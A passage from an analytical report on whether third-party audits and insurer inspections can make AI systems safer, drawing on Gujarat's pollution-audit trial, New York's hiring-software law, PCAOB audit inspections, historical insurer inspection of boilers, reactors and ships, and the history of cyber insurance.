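The plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below plants under the old system about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it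 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

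Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed, but they argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checks the auditor's work, the auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Even if someone repeats a few readings, an auditor who needs the plant's business next year still gains from a reputation for leniency. The researchers tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 a plant and a benefit of $7,300, but warn that the effect could fade if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

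In 2012 Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors, but it did not introduce these measures until 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice.

### Would it work for AI?

An AI agent is in some ways easier to recheck than a chimney, whose emissions change from day to day. A second tester can run the same 1,000 conversations on a saved version of the agent, or match the same refunds against the card processor's list. Rechecking a fifth of audits would also catch most habitual cheats, since an auditor who falsified ten audits would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them rechecked.

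Insurers could look for the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors, a cluster of results just below the limit. If a standard allowed 2% wrong answers and most certified agents had error rates between 1.5% and 2%, an underwriter should suspect the testers, or that developers had tuned their agents to the test.

Auditors would be harder to assign at random to the companies that train the most capable AI models than they were in Gujarat. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms doing similar work, but few organisations can examine a frontier AI company. A new auditor might also need months to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive.

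Judgements are also harder to recheck than measurements, because two competent experts can honestly disagree about whether a model's risk is "low". If the first expert's bonus depended on agreeing with the second, the first would have a reason to guess the second's opinion and report that instead of their own.

Changing who pays would not remove the company's influence over what the auditor sees. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its risk report, for example, though it chose not to. An auditor who wants access again next year may soften a finding even if the company has never paid for the work.

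### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an AI audit but leaves employers to decide whether they need one. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers may not use certain automated hiring tools unless they ensure that a bias audit was done and give the required notices. The employer hires an independent auditor every year and publishes the results.

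The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied, since some may not have used automated hiring tools. The law also covers a tool only if it influences the decision enough, for instance because its score outweighs every other criterion. Each employer judges whether its own use meets that test, and an audit could be required of one employer but not of another using identical software.

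Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and notes that discrimination cases can cost far more. An employer with a bad result could therefore be better off risking the fine than publishing evidence for a lawsuit.

Enforcement relied on complaints, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know an employer is using. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144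 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller also criticised how the department reviewed the bias audits themselves. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

In Gujarat, about 70% of plants submitted their audits in each year of the trial. This isn't directly comparable with New York's 5%, because many of the 391 employers there may have had nothing to audit. But Gujarat's regulator could use plants' products and waste water volumes to identify most of those that needed an audit, and it could cut off the electricity of a plant that didn't submit one.

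### Identical security reports

An underwriter who asks the refund agent's developer for a SOC 2 report also has to consider how carefully the auditor worked. In May 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body that created SOC 2, warned that some audit firms were relying too heavily on outside software platforms to help produce the reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the risk of a firm giving different clients identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

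The AICPA relies on peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. A copied report can look adequate by itself, so the AICPA now advises reviewers who see warning signs to compare several reports, often about five, from different partners at the firm. It also advises them to ask whether the auditor could have done the work in the time it took. The AICPA did not say how common copied reports were. An insurer that receives SOC 2 reports from many applicants can compare them in the same way.

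Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, which summarises an article in Inc. magazine, reports that a whistleblower investigation accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of generating fraudulent audit reports and fabricating evidence of controls for hundreds of customers. Delve disputed parts of the allegations, which were unresolved when the article appeared.

### How American regulators inspect financial auditors

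Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to oversee the auditors of American public companies. The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the rest every three years.

The inspectors choose most audits for review because those audits look risky, and pick some at random. Part I.A of the inspection report contains the most serious findings, which are audits where the auditor signed an opinion without obtaining enough suitable evidence to support it. The table combines figures from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, its earlier *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*, and the Ohio Society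 of CPAs' *PCAOB report notes significant audit improvement across largest accounting firms* (2025).

| Audit firms | Inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% |
| Smaller firms that belong to global networks | 35% | 26% |
| Smaller firms outside those networks | 67% | 61% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% |

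Inspectors look for risky audits, so these rates probably overstate how common such faults are. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The Center represents the audit profession, but the distinction is fair, because an auditor can reach the right conclusion with too little evidence. Even then, anyone relying on the auditor's signature has received less assurance than it implies.

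The Big Four's rate fell to 8% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. The Big Four's drop could reflect better auditing or weaker inspection. Under President Trump, the Securities and Exchange Commission replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, sharply cut its budget and required it to reduce staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises the possibility of weaker inspection but concedes that any answer is speculative, because the PCAOB's internal processes are secret.

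Some evidence counts against a general softening of inspections. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that PCAOB staff found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected in 2025. The Big Four's rate had also been as low as 12% in 2020. Outsiders can at least argue about a published rate, whatever the explanation for 2025, but no such rate seems to exist for AI audits.

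### Do insurers want honest audits?

The earlier example of 1,000 applicants gives some support to Trout and colleagues' argument that insurers will push auditors to do better work. Suppose one insurer requires the technical test and charges those who pass $19,100, while a rival charges everyone $33,300 without testing. The 690 applicants who can pass go to the first insurer. The rival is left with the 310 who would fail, and can expect to pay out about $48,700 on each. It will have to start testing, raise its prices or leave the market.

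An insurer that requires too little testing may not be corrected by its losses for years, because liability claims can arrive long after the sale. In the meantime it may grow quickly, since customers generally prefer a quote within an hour to two weeks of testing. A careful insurer can therefore lose business before its caution results in lower claims.

The person who decides how strict to be may also not work for the company that pays the claims. Suppose a managing general agent collects $10 million in premiums on AI cover for an insurer and keeps a 25% commission. If claims come to $6 million, the insurer has $1.5 million left before its other costs. If lax underwriting doubles the claims to $12 million, the insurer loses $4.5 million, and the agent still has its $2.5 million. The insurer can reduce this problem by tying part of the commission to profits, making the agent share losses,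 or dropping a careless agent. An underwriter or reinsurer who relies on the agent's tests should find out which of these terms apply.

AIUC combines more of these roles than most, because it writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests and sells the insurance. If it fails an agent, it could lose both a certified customer and an insurance sale. Schellman makes the final decision on certification, which provides some separation, but it relies partly on AIUC's test results.

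Trout and colleagues disclose on their title page that four of them, including Trout, work for AIUC. To support involving insurers, they point out that in 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. But AIUC has an insurer's incentive to check carefully only to the extent that its own income falls when claims rise. AIUC also does two jobs that the group's plan for the industry assigns to different kinds of organisation. Under the plan, advisory bodies write standards and accredit auditors, while insurers and managing general agents sell cover.

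### Proposals for changing who pays and who checks

A common fund would be the closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform. Insurers could add a charge to every AI policy, pay it into the fund and let the fund assign an auditor to each customer. If an audit of the refund agent cost $3,000, rechecking a random fifth of audits at the same price would raise the average cost to $3,600. All insurers would have to join, because otherwise an airline that disliked its assigned auditor could buy cover elsewhere.

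Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, contracts to include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms.

They also propose an accreditation programme, with different grades and specialisms for auditors of frontier AI companies. Accreditation could keep out incompetent auditors, but it would not give competent ones a reason to report bad news. All of Gujarat's auditors were certified, with qualified engineers and chemists on their teams, and they still reported false readings.

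Accreditation needs someone to inspect auditors' work and withdraw approval when the work is poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and auditors could lose their accreditation. Recent changes at the PCAOB suggest such a body also needs protection from sudden changes to its leadership and budget.

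Another proposal is for governments to license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to certify AI systems or their developers. California's SB 813 proposed a version of this in 2025, but it did not become law that year. As introduced, the bill would have let a certified developer use its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Supporters hope this protection will persuade developers to accept stricter checks than the law could otherwise impose.

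The risk is that a weak standard would protect developers from liability as well as a strong one. If developers choose and pay the licensed bodies, they will prefer whichever one certifies most easily, and the legal defence makes its certificate worth more to them than an ordinary audit report. The size of the risk would depend largely on how readily the state revoked licences and whether an injured person could overcome the defence by showing that the developer had been careless.

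Insurers might not correct the problem either. If a certificate protected the refund agent's developer from lawsuits, the developer's liability insurer would face fewer claims and could charge less, even if the agent was no safer.

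## What happened in industries where insurers inspect before they insure?

Insurers have relied on inspectors for boilers, electrical goods, nuclear reactors and ships, in some cases for well over a century. In anaesthesia, they instead provided their files of old malpractice claims. Accidents became rarer in all five fields, but laws, lawsuits and engineering changed over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the decline insurers caused.

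### Steam boilers

In the 1850s an American boiler exploded almost every four days, according to the company history of HSB, an insurer that now sells AI cover. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana blew up on the Mississippi and more than 1,800 people died. Many factory owners assumed that their boilers would explode one day and kill a worker or two. The Polytechnic Club, a science discussion group in Hartford, Connecticut, thought inspections could make boilers safer. This idea led to the founding of HSB in 1866, as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

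Munich Re, which owns HSB, describes the insurance as secondary to preventing explosions. The insurance gave owners a reason to have their boilers inspected. It also guaranteed the quality of the inspection, because an insurer that passed a bad boiler would have to pay for the damage. An owner who ignored the inspector could lose coverage.

*The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (Scientific American, 1871) quotes a letter from one of the company's inspectors about a visit. The inspector found sediment eight inches deep at the back of the boiler, stretching forward more than four feet, and had to break it up with a hammer and chisel. The engineer in charge had objected to the examination, saying he had cleaned the boilers only three days before. Sediment like this keeps water away from the metal, which can then overheat and fail. An insurer that relied on the cleaning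 schedule would have missed it.

Explosions became much rarer, but a fair test of the inspections would compare insured boilers with uninsured ones of the same age and pressure, and no such comparison seems to be available. Even that comparison could mislead, because owners who invited an inspector in were probably more careful to begin with. The law also changed. Massachusetts wrote detailed boiler rules after a 1905 explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, and American mechanical engineers followed with a national code that many states adopted.

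Germany separated boiler inspectors from insurers. Devanney argues in *Underwriter Certification of Nuclear* that the country's independent inspection bodies, the TÜVs, eventually achieved an excellent safety record while competing for customers. Boilers now run at up to 300 bar, compared with 10 bar on the steamboat Sultana. If boilers became safe both where insurers did the inspecting and where independent bodies did, competent inspection may have been essential, but the inspector's employer probably didn't need to be the one paying for explosions.

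### Electrical goods and fire engines

Boiler inspectors examine boilers one at a time, whereas Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tests a design, and every copy can then carry its mark. Property insurers founded UL in 1894, when electrical equipment was a new fire hazard, but they no longer fund it. Trout and colleagues describe the mark as an informal test of insurability that shops and wholesalers also use. Electrical codes in the United States, Canada and Mexico require certain products to be certified by an approved body such as UL. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers also founded, writes the American code.

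One example is the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects the irregular current of a sparking wire. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard in late 1996, and the American electrical code began to require the device in 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent half or more of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

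Trout and colleagues cite this 27% fall as evidence that the standards save lives. The standards may well have helped, but the code applies mainly to new wiring, so many older homes never got the device. Safer appliances and rewiring would also have reduced fires. The figures also provide no evidence about premiums, since electricians installed the device because the code required it.

Insurers also grade whole towns. The Insurance Services Office, which wrote the generative AI exclusions, scores a community's fire protection from 0 to 105.5, using a schedule that evolved from one published in 1915. The fire department's equipment, staffing and training earn up to 50 points, the water supply up to 40 and emergency communications up to 10. Prevention work, such as fire-safety education, can add up to 5.5 more. Homes in a town with a better rating generally cost less to insure. This gives towns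 only an indirect incentive to improve, because the town council decides whether to buy a fire engine but homeowners get the discount.

A second schedule uses more than 1,200 data points to grade how well communities adopt and enforce building codes. Trout and colleagues write that the discounts "exist because the schedules work", and cite a National Institute of Building Sciences finding that adopting updated codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. But that ratio measures the benefit of the codes, not of the schedules or the discounts. Even if the discounts had achieved nothing, and every town had adopted the codes because its state required it, the ratio would still be 11 to 1.

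Researchers could test the discounts by comparing towns where a better grade lowers premiums a lot with similar towns where it hardly lowers them. If the discounts work, the first group should improve its codes and fire protection faster.

### Nuclear power stations

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is an association through which insurers share the liability risk of American reactors. Its engineers look for risks during design, construction and operation, according to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*. Their site visits supplement inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The broker WTW, in *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), presents insurers' engineering checks as one of the factors that decide whether a new reactor project goes ahead.

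ANI's inspectors give each site an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to its base premium. Engineering reports like these account for the premium differences of up to about 40% that Trout and colleagues present as a model for AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that the ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with the industry body's safety index, which is normally private. This suggests that the ratings measure something real. But the three organisations inspect the same plants and talk to one another, so we should expect some agreement even if one of them adds little information.

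The ratings also rely on judgement more than is usual in car or home insurance. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress prepared for the NRC, explains that nuclear insurers have no significant loss history and so can't set prices by actuarial methods. ANI supplied much of that part of the report.

Even so, the insurers' judgement was once better than the official estimate. A 1981 analysis of their premiums implied that they expected one serious accident for every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned study in 1975 had estimated one every 20,000 years. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual events that found the insurers' figure more accurate.

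The insurers' success may have been partly luck, because premiums include extra charges for uncertainty and capital, which make the implied accident rate higher than the rate the insurers believed. Hindsight is a less likely explanation, because Arceneaux and colleagues report that premiums rose only modestly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

Since then, American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another accident that damaged a core. At a rate of one per 400 reactor-years, about ten would have occurred. By the rule of three, the true rate is now probably below one per 1,300 reactor-years. The insurers' inspections may have contributed to the improvement, but after Three Mile Island the NRC also tightened its rules and the industry founded its own inspection body. Nobody can separate the effects of these three measures, because all of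 them applied to every plant.

According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*, reactor owners pay for $500 million of private liability cover at each site. Federal law requires large power reactors to carry this cover, and all of their operators buy it from ANI. An owner that ANI refused would have great difficulty operating, which gives ANI leverage that few insurers have.

### Ships

Classification societies are private bodies that set technical rules for ships and check that ships meet them. Their surveyors examine the hull and machinery during construction and at regular intervals afterwards. Insurers rely on the certificate the society issues, and a ship that loses it often loses its insurance too. The owner chooses the society and pays for the surveys, just as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their pollution auditors.

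Devanney, who wants a similar system for nuclear power, thinks competition between societies helps keep them honest. A society that is too strict loses owners to its rivals, while one that is too lax presumably loses insurers' trust. He concedes that the societies don't always get the balance right.

The oil tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The ship was 24 years old, and its hull was badly corroded. RINA, an Italian classification society, had taken over the ship's classification in 1998 and renewed its certificate weeks before the spill. A Paris court convicted RINA, the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total in 2008, and France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

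Shipowners can see at once that a classification society is strict, because it demands expensive repairs, but insurers may not discover that one is lax until a ship sinks. Even then, they may learn little from one loss about the society's other certificates. When societies compete, strict ones therefore lose business sooner than lax ones, and an AI certifier would face the same problem.

Large tanker spills have become far less common since the 1970s, but classification is only one of several possible reasons. After the Erika oil spill, the European Union tightened its supervision of classification societies and sped up the removal of single-hull tankers. Navigation also improved, and port inspections and heavier liability for oil pollution gave owners reasons to run safer ships.

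### Anaesthesia

In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists reviewed insurers' files on closed malpractice claims, whatever their outcome. A file typically held the medical records, statements from the people involved, experts' opinions and the amount paid. No inspector visited an operating theatre, so the project is an example of insurers learning from losses rather than inspecting before they insure.

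A single hospital might go years without a death caused by anaesthesia, but when anaesthetists read hundreds of files together, they saw the same accidents repeatedly. Many patients had died or suffered brain damage because they were not getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed in time. In some cases the breathing tube had gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Two monitors that can reveal such problems early became routine. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood through a clip on the finger, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which shows whether the tube is in the right place.

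Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to sharply reduce deaths and make insurance easier to get. The project probably did help, but the anaesthesiologists' society adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, when the project had barely begun. The project's researchers later found that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell between 1975 and 2000, but that the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the two monitors. Even that comparison is limited, because claim files don't show how many operations went well, so they can reveal how patients are harmed but not how often.

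The project also needed insurers to let outsiders read their files. AI insurers would have to give outsiders the same access to their claims, and their lawyers may object for the same reasons companies are reluctant to keep near-miss logs.

### Do insurers make anyone safer?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in a 2012 article, which they condensed for the Cato Institute as *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, that insurers often regulate safety better than governments do. Unlike a government agency, an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. Once the customer has paid the premium, the insurer also gains from every loss it prevents. A regulator usually has to either require a safeguard or not, but an insurer can offer a discount for it and let each customer decide. For example, car insurers often gave a 20% discount to owners who fitted a tracking device that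 helps police find stolen cars.

Some of Ben-Shahar and Logue's best evidence comes from workers' compensation. When insurers base an employer's premium on its own injury record, workplaces seem to become safer, especially at larger firms. Ben-Shahar and Logue also point to crash tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which encouraged carmakers to improve their designs. They wanted to overturn the usual view that insurance merely pays for losses, according to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship.

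Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that most of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance itself causes. Suppose a group of factories would have 100 boiler explosions a year without insurance. Insurance makes the owners less careful, and the number rises to 130. The insurers then start inspecting, and it falls to 110, which is still ten more than without insurance. On this view, insurers count as regulators only if the number falls below 100.

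Trout lists several findings that support the sceptics. Cohen and Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Baker and Griffith found that insurers of company directors often do little to prevent corporate misconduct. Talesh found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits rather than on treating staff fairly. A liability insurer can save money by reducing harm or by making harm harder to prove, and may choose whichever is cheaper.

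On the other side, Trout cites research by Jin and Vasserman on American drivers who let their insurer monitor them. These drivers were safer than average to begin with, and became 30% safer. Yin, Kunreuther and White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks at petrol stations. Michigan had a state fund that charged safe and risky owners the same. After the state closed it and left owners to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than a fifth. This is better evidence than most because the researchers could compare Michigan with a neighbouring state that kept its fund.

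However, neither result settles the argument with Abraham and Schwarcz. The drivers already had insurance before they accepted monitoring, the Michigan owners already had cover from the state, and the employers were already insured before their premiums began to follow their injury records. These findings show that adding monitoring or risk-based prices to insurance reduces accidents, but not that insurance with these features leads to fewer accidents than no insurance.

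The weaker conclusion may be enough for AI. The airline with the refund agent probably already has silent coverage under policies whose insurers never examined the agent. Replacing that coverage with a policy that depends on an inspection could reduce losses even if Abraham and Schwarcz are right.

Insurers will not always think an inspection is worth the cost. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that it is often cheaper to believe what applicants write and investigate only those who later make a claim, as Travelers did with ICS. This protects the insurer's money and gives applicants some reason to be honest. But it does not protect people near a boiler, because the investigation happens only after the boiler has exploded.

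Insurers also pay more attention to large risks. People in the industry told Trout that insurers focus disproportionately on policies with limits above roughly $100 million. Trout's review of research on pollution found a similar pattern. Insurance seemed to reduce catastrophic spills and leaks, but it did little to reduce frequent, minor pollution or made it worse. The largest AI policies on sale have limits of about $50 million, and a refund agent mostly makes small mistakes, so an insurer may give the airline little more than a questionnaire and a standard price.

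Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, divide insurers' influence on safety into seven activities: pricing by risk, underwriting, contract design, claims management, loss prevention, research and education, and dealing with public regulators. Much of the progress in electrical safety and anaesthesia came through shared research and standards. An insurer that pays for such work also helps its competitors, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. An insurer can introduce discounts more easily on its own, but there is little evidence that they made boilers, towns or reactors safer.

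### How AI differs from boilers and ships

Six conditions made inspection useful to insurers in the older industries. No industry met all of them perfectly, and AI agents meet fewer of them than most of those industries did.

| Condition | Boilers | Electrical goods | Reactors | Ships | Anaesthesia | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of failure are physical and stable | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
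| An inspector can see the condition that matters | Yes, from inside | Yes, in a laboratory | Mostly | Partly; corrosion can be hard to reach | With monitors | Partly; settings and logs, but not why a model answers as it does |
| The thing changes slowly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Units are comparable | Fairly | Yes, within a design | Few units | Fairly | Fairly | Only in narrow roles |
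| Claims or accidents lead to better standards | Yes | Yes | Accidents do; large claims are rare | Yes, often after disasters | Yes | Hardly yet |
| Insurers can refuse cover and make it hurt | Yes | Yes, with help from codes | Yes | Yes, but owners can switch societies | Often | Rarely |

The first condition matters because it lets an inspector's experience accumulate. Sediment damages a boiler today for the same reason it did in 1871, but an AI agent's failures can depend on the wording of a request or on a new trick, so an inspector who has examined a hundred agents may still not know what to look for in the next one.

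The speed of change is an even bigger difference. The arc-fault device took about four years to go from UL's investigation to the electrical code. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If that trend lasted, it would double twelve times in four years. AIUC revises its standard for AI agents every quarter to keep up, while ISO/IEC 42001 will probably go about five years between revisions.

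Frequent revision makes it harder to learn from claims. If a liability claim takes three years to settle, AIUC will have revised its standard about a dozen times since the agent passed. By the time the insurer learns that a test missed an important fault, that test might no longer exist. AI insurers could learn sooner by pooling reports of incidents and near misses instead of waiting for claims to close.

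AI is easier to inspect in other ways. A tester can run 5,000 refund conversations to see how often the agent fails, which Hartford's inspectors couldn't do with a boiler. If the agent pays the wrong passenger, the tester can replay that conversation with a single setting changed to find the cause. The tester can use an exact copy of the agent's software, whereas a reactor can be tested this way only in a simulation. The test still needs realistic passengers and a booking system that behaves like the real one.

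An agent's software can also record every booking it looks up and every refund it sends, whereas the Hartford inspector had to rely on the engineer's account of what had happened three days earlier. An AI inspector can compare the agent's log with the card processor's records without visiting the airline. A developer that fixes a fault can update every copy of the agent within days, while electricians had to install the arc-fault device home by home.

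The last condition depends more on the insurance market than on the technology. An airline that fails one insurer's test can go to another that quotes within an hour, or rely on the silent coverage it already has. If its ordinary policies excluded AI and its business partners required proof of AI cover, the airline would lose business when an insurer refused it, so it would have a strong reason to fix whatever the inspector had found.

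## What does cyber insurance show about pricing software risk?

The history of cyber insurance is the closest available test of inspection-based pricing for AI. Cyber insurers, like AI insurers, cover software that may change several times during a policy, and they began by inspecting it. They have also spent nearly thirty years competing for customers who can switch to whichever insurer asks the fewest questions.

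### From audits to the shortest questionnaire

The first cyber insurance prices were guesses. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) describes how Ty Sagalow of the insurer AIG priced cover for the income a company loses when attackers flood its website with traffic. AIG had no past claims to learn from, so Sagalow's team treated an attack like a fire and asked technology managers how often attacks would happen and how long they would last. Sagalow later called the result "a complete guess". The cover was still profitable, with AIG reportedly selling $100 million of it at a loss ratio of 11%.

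Several early insurers also inspected their customers. Hiscox assessed applicants' security and that of their internet providers. AIG gave a 25% discount to companies that the National Computer Security Association had audited and certified. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best-performing insurers spent up to 30 cents of every premium dollar helping customers avoid losses.

Most of this inspection disappeared as the market grew. Stolen personal data became the main source of claims, and cover stayed profitable. In 2018 the median American cyber loss ratio was 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance overall. Profits attracted more insurers, which competed by cutting prices, broadening their cover and replacing audits with questionnaires. According to Woods and Wolff, companies bought from the insurers with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest required safeguards.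 An underwriter quoted in PartnerRe's *Cyber Insurance The Markets View 2020* complained that brokers often wouldn't work with insurers that asked for "too much" information.

Insurers put more effort into responding to data breaches. They negotiated lower rates with specialist firms and brought in lawyers early, because lawsuits were the largest cost. This saved money but did not make breaches less likely.

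### The ransomware years

Starting in 2018, ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, became the biggest source of losses, and criminals attacked small firms as well as large ones. The market's loss ratio rose from 44.8% in 2019 to 67.8% in 2020, with increases at 15 of the 20 largest insurers, according to rating agency AM Best's figures in Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Totally Reassess Approach to ‘Grim’ Cyber Insurance Market* (2021).

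Prices were slow to follow. NAIC (2021), the association of American state insurance regulators, reported that the average cost of a policy rose by only 0.38% in 2020. Actuarial Review's *Cyber Challenges* reports that prices rose 11.1% in the last quarter of that year and 18% in the first quarter of 2021. Many customers eventually paid two or three times as much as before.

Insurers also became stricter. Many now require multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for intruders. They scan applicants' internet-facing systems from outside, which takes minutes, and can keep scanning throughout the policy. Some also get data on security settings from cloud companies. In 2021, more than twenty years after the first cyber policies, several large insurers formed CyberAcuView to analyse their pooled data.

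Loss ratios then fell, but this doesn't show that the new checks worked. If an insurer doubles its premiums and pays the same claims, its loss ratio drops from 67.8% to 33.9%.

### Why AI insurance might go the same way

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurers to repeat this history. Schwarcz and Abraham had already made the sceptical case about insurers as regulators, and Wolff and Woods wrote the history of cyber insurance.

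Companies had to report thefts of personal data but few other cyber incidents, so insurers didn't know how often those happened or what they cost. When attackers changed their methods, past claims became a poor guide to the next year's claims. An insurer could have made up for this by examining each applicant closely, but that takes time and specialists. A questionnaire takes less of both, but a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly.

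An insurer that pays to examine applicants' security properly risks losing customers to rivals that don't. Most insurers therefore base premiums on revenue and industry, which are easy to check and may be enough to keep the insurer solvent. But a company that improves its security then sees little change in its premium, so it has little financial reason to improve.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that insurers often don't know which safeguards work. One reason is that the lawyers overseeing an investigation sometimes don't want the safeguards recorded. An insurer can then have thousands of claims on file without knowing which safeguards failed.

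Schwarcz and Wolff think all of this applies to AI, and that AI systems are even harder to assess. They make exceptions for driverless cars, whose crashes are hard to hide, and for narrow performance guarantees like Munich Re's. For everything else, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers. They understate how much security affects cyber premiums, since some insurers give discounts of up to 25% for it.

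### Can a crude price still do some good?

Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to adjust premiums for the precautions a particular AI company takes, but argues that crude premiums can still reduce harm. Economists distinguish the care a driver takes on each mile from the number of miles driven, which they call the activity level. A premium based on a company's size and industry rises with activity, although it doesn't reward care. Trout is mainly concerned with the companies that train the most capable models, because competition may lead them to deploy those models too quickly. A premium would make them pay now for some of the harm they may cause later.

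This works only if the premium rises with the risky activity. The $12,960 premium calculated earlier for the refund agent comes to about 6.5 cents for each of its 200,000 conversations. If the airline moved another 200,000 conversations from clerks to the agent, an insurer that charged per conversation would double the premium, while one that charged by revenue would leave it unchanged, because the airline would have the same passengers and sales. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to charge by AI usage. Even the doubled premium wouldn't discourage the airline much if each conversation saved $2 of a clerk's time.

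An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a safeguard, even if it can't calculate how much the safeguard is worth. Cyber insurers did this with multi-factor authentication, and *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) suggests that AI insurers could do the same with defences against prompt injection. The paper presents cyber insurers' agreement on such requirements as proof that lasting safeguards can be found. But insurers could agree on a safeguard that does little to reduce claims, so the claims data matter more than the agreement.

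Trout also argues that cyber insurers have priced the market as a whole quite well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet the American cyber loss ratio for the year was only 32.4%. That low ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the loss fell on other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies.

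Loss ratios began rising before the pandemic at most of the large insurers in a table compiled by Woods and Wolff, and were higher in 2019 than in 2018. Trout blames the losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic's sudden shift to remote work, which probably contributed. Trout concedes that good results for the whole market are little evidence of whether insurers charge each customer the right price.

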